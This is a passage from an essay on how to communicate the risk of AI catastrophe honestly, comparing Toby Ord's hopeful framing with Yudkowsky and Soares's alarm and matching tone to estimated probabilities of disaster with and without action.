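Experts have practical reasons, as well as personal integrity, to state their views in full. If every expert softens their views to seem reasonable, other experts and politicians will underestimate how worried they are. Someone who hears only that AI "poses some risks" will also think a drastic remedy such as a worldwide ban is absurd, because they haven't heard the beliefs behind it. And if the public later learns that campaigners toned down their warnings, it may stop trusting them.

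But an honest speaker still has to choose what to emphasise. Someone who thinks disaster is 90% likely can't honestly say that things will probably be fine, but can spend most of a speech on a treaty that would help. Being honest also means admitting how uncertain an estimate is. A speaker who sincerely says "everyone will die" but leaves out that many experts put the chance far lower misleads the audience about what people know.

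If speakers should say what they believe, Ord and Yudkowsky would each be wrong to imitate the other, so the argument supports Ord as much as MIRI. It does count slightly against Ord's decision not to describe the more radical futures he considers plausible, for fear of putting readers off. But he is open in the book about his general expectation that humanity will change, and he has explained his caution in interviews, so this is a minor fault.

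### Complacency, haste and fatalism

Critics of hope say that people who hear that humanity will succeed may leave the work to others. Research on climate messages suggests this depends on the kind of hope, and Ord mostly describes success as something people have to bring about. He also keeps the one-in-six estimate in view. His forecast of success is the passage most likely to encourage complacency. He could drop it without weakening his case for action, since that case requires only a real chance of reaching a good future.

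The prospect of a wonderful future can also tempt people to hurry, especially if AI could cure most diseases. Forethought describes a choice between speeding AI up to reach abundance sooner and slowing it down so that humanity becomes wiser and safer first. On Ord's figures, waiting would lose little, because so little of the universe passes out of reach each year.

That reply works for humanity over trillions of years, but not for everyone alive now. About 60 million people die each year, and someone with an incurable illness could reasonably want powerful AI soon even if it were dangerous. The best answer to them is that it would be wrong to gamble with the lives of billions of other people, most of whom haven't agreed to the risk and many of whom have much longer to live.

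Critics say that doom framing breeds fatalism. In the model behind *The Paradox of Doom*, people who may die can still invest in the future because their children will benefit, but extinction would leave no children to benefit. If the population stays the same size and we ignore other reasons for impatience, a family therefore discounts the future at exactly the annual risk of extinction.

The size of this effect depends on the odds. A risk of one in six per century is about 0.18% a year, which would reduce the value of a benefit 50 years away by only about 9%. An even chance of extinction every decade would reduce it by 97%. Readers therefore have little reason to give up on long-term projects if they accept Ord's estimate, but much more reason if they accept a far grimmer one.

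The model also keeps the risk constant. When a danger is brief and people can reduce it, Thorstad's weekend is a better comparison, and high odds are a reason to work harder. A writer who believes in such a danger can answer the charge of fatalism by explaining why it will pass and how to get through it. Hiding the odds to keep people motivated would also be unfair, because people need them for other decisions, such as whether to save for old age.

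### Matching the tone to the facts

Much of the argument about tone is really about two numbers: the chance of catastrophe if people do nothing, and the chance if they take the recommended action. The first determines how alarmed people should be, and the second how much they can hope for. The difference between the two shows how much the action matters. These invented examples show how the tone should change:

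| Chance if nobody acts | Chance if people act | A fitting tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | Calm; the action may be worth taking, but there is no call for alarm |
| 17% | 2% | Serious and hopeful, with the action given plenty of space |
| 90% | 10% | Alarmed, with the remedy close behind and hope that depends on it |
| 90% | 89% | Grim; admit that nobody has a good remedy and ask for help finding one |

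Ord's view is close to the second row. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* belongs near the third, because Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban would work. The invented message "Nothing can stop it" would fit only a more extreme version of the fourth. The same message can therefore be honest in one situation and misleading in another. When experts disagree about the numbers, as they do about AI, a fair writer gives the range and says which figure they believe and why.

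A forecast needs a third number, the chance that people will take the action. In the third row, a 5% chance of action makes the overall chance of catastrophe 86%, and a 95% chance of action makes it 14%. Ord's prediction that "we will rise to" the challenges and Yudkowsky's "I expect that we all die" both depend on guesses about this number. It is also the only one of the three that the message can change, since people are more likely to join an effort they think others will join. Writers can explain the danger and the remedy without predicting whether humanity will adopt it, but anyone asked for a prediction should give an honest one.
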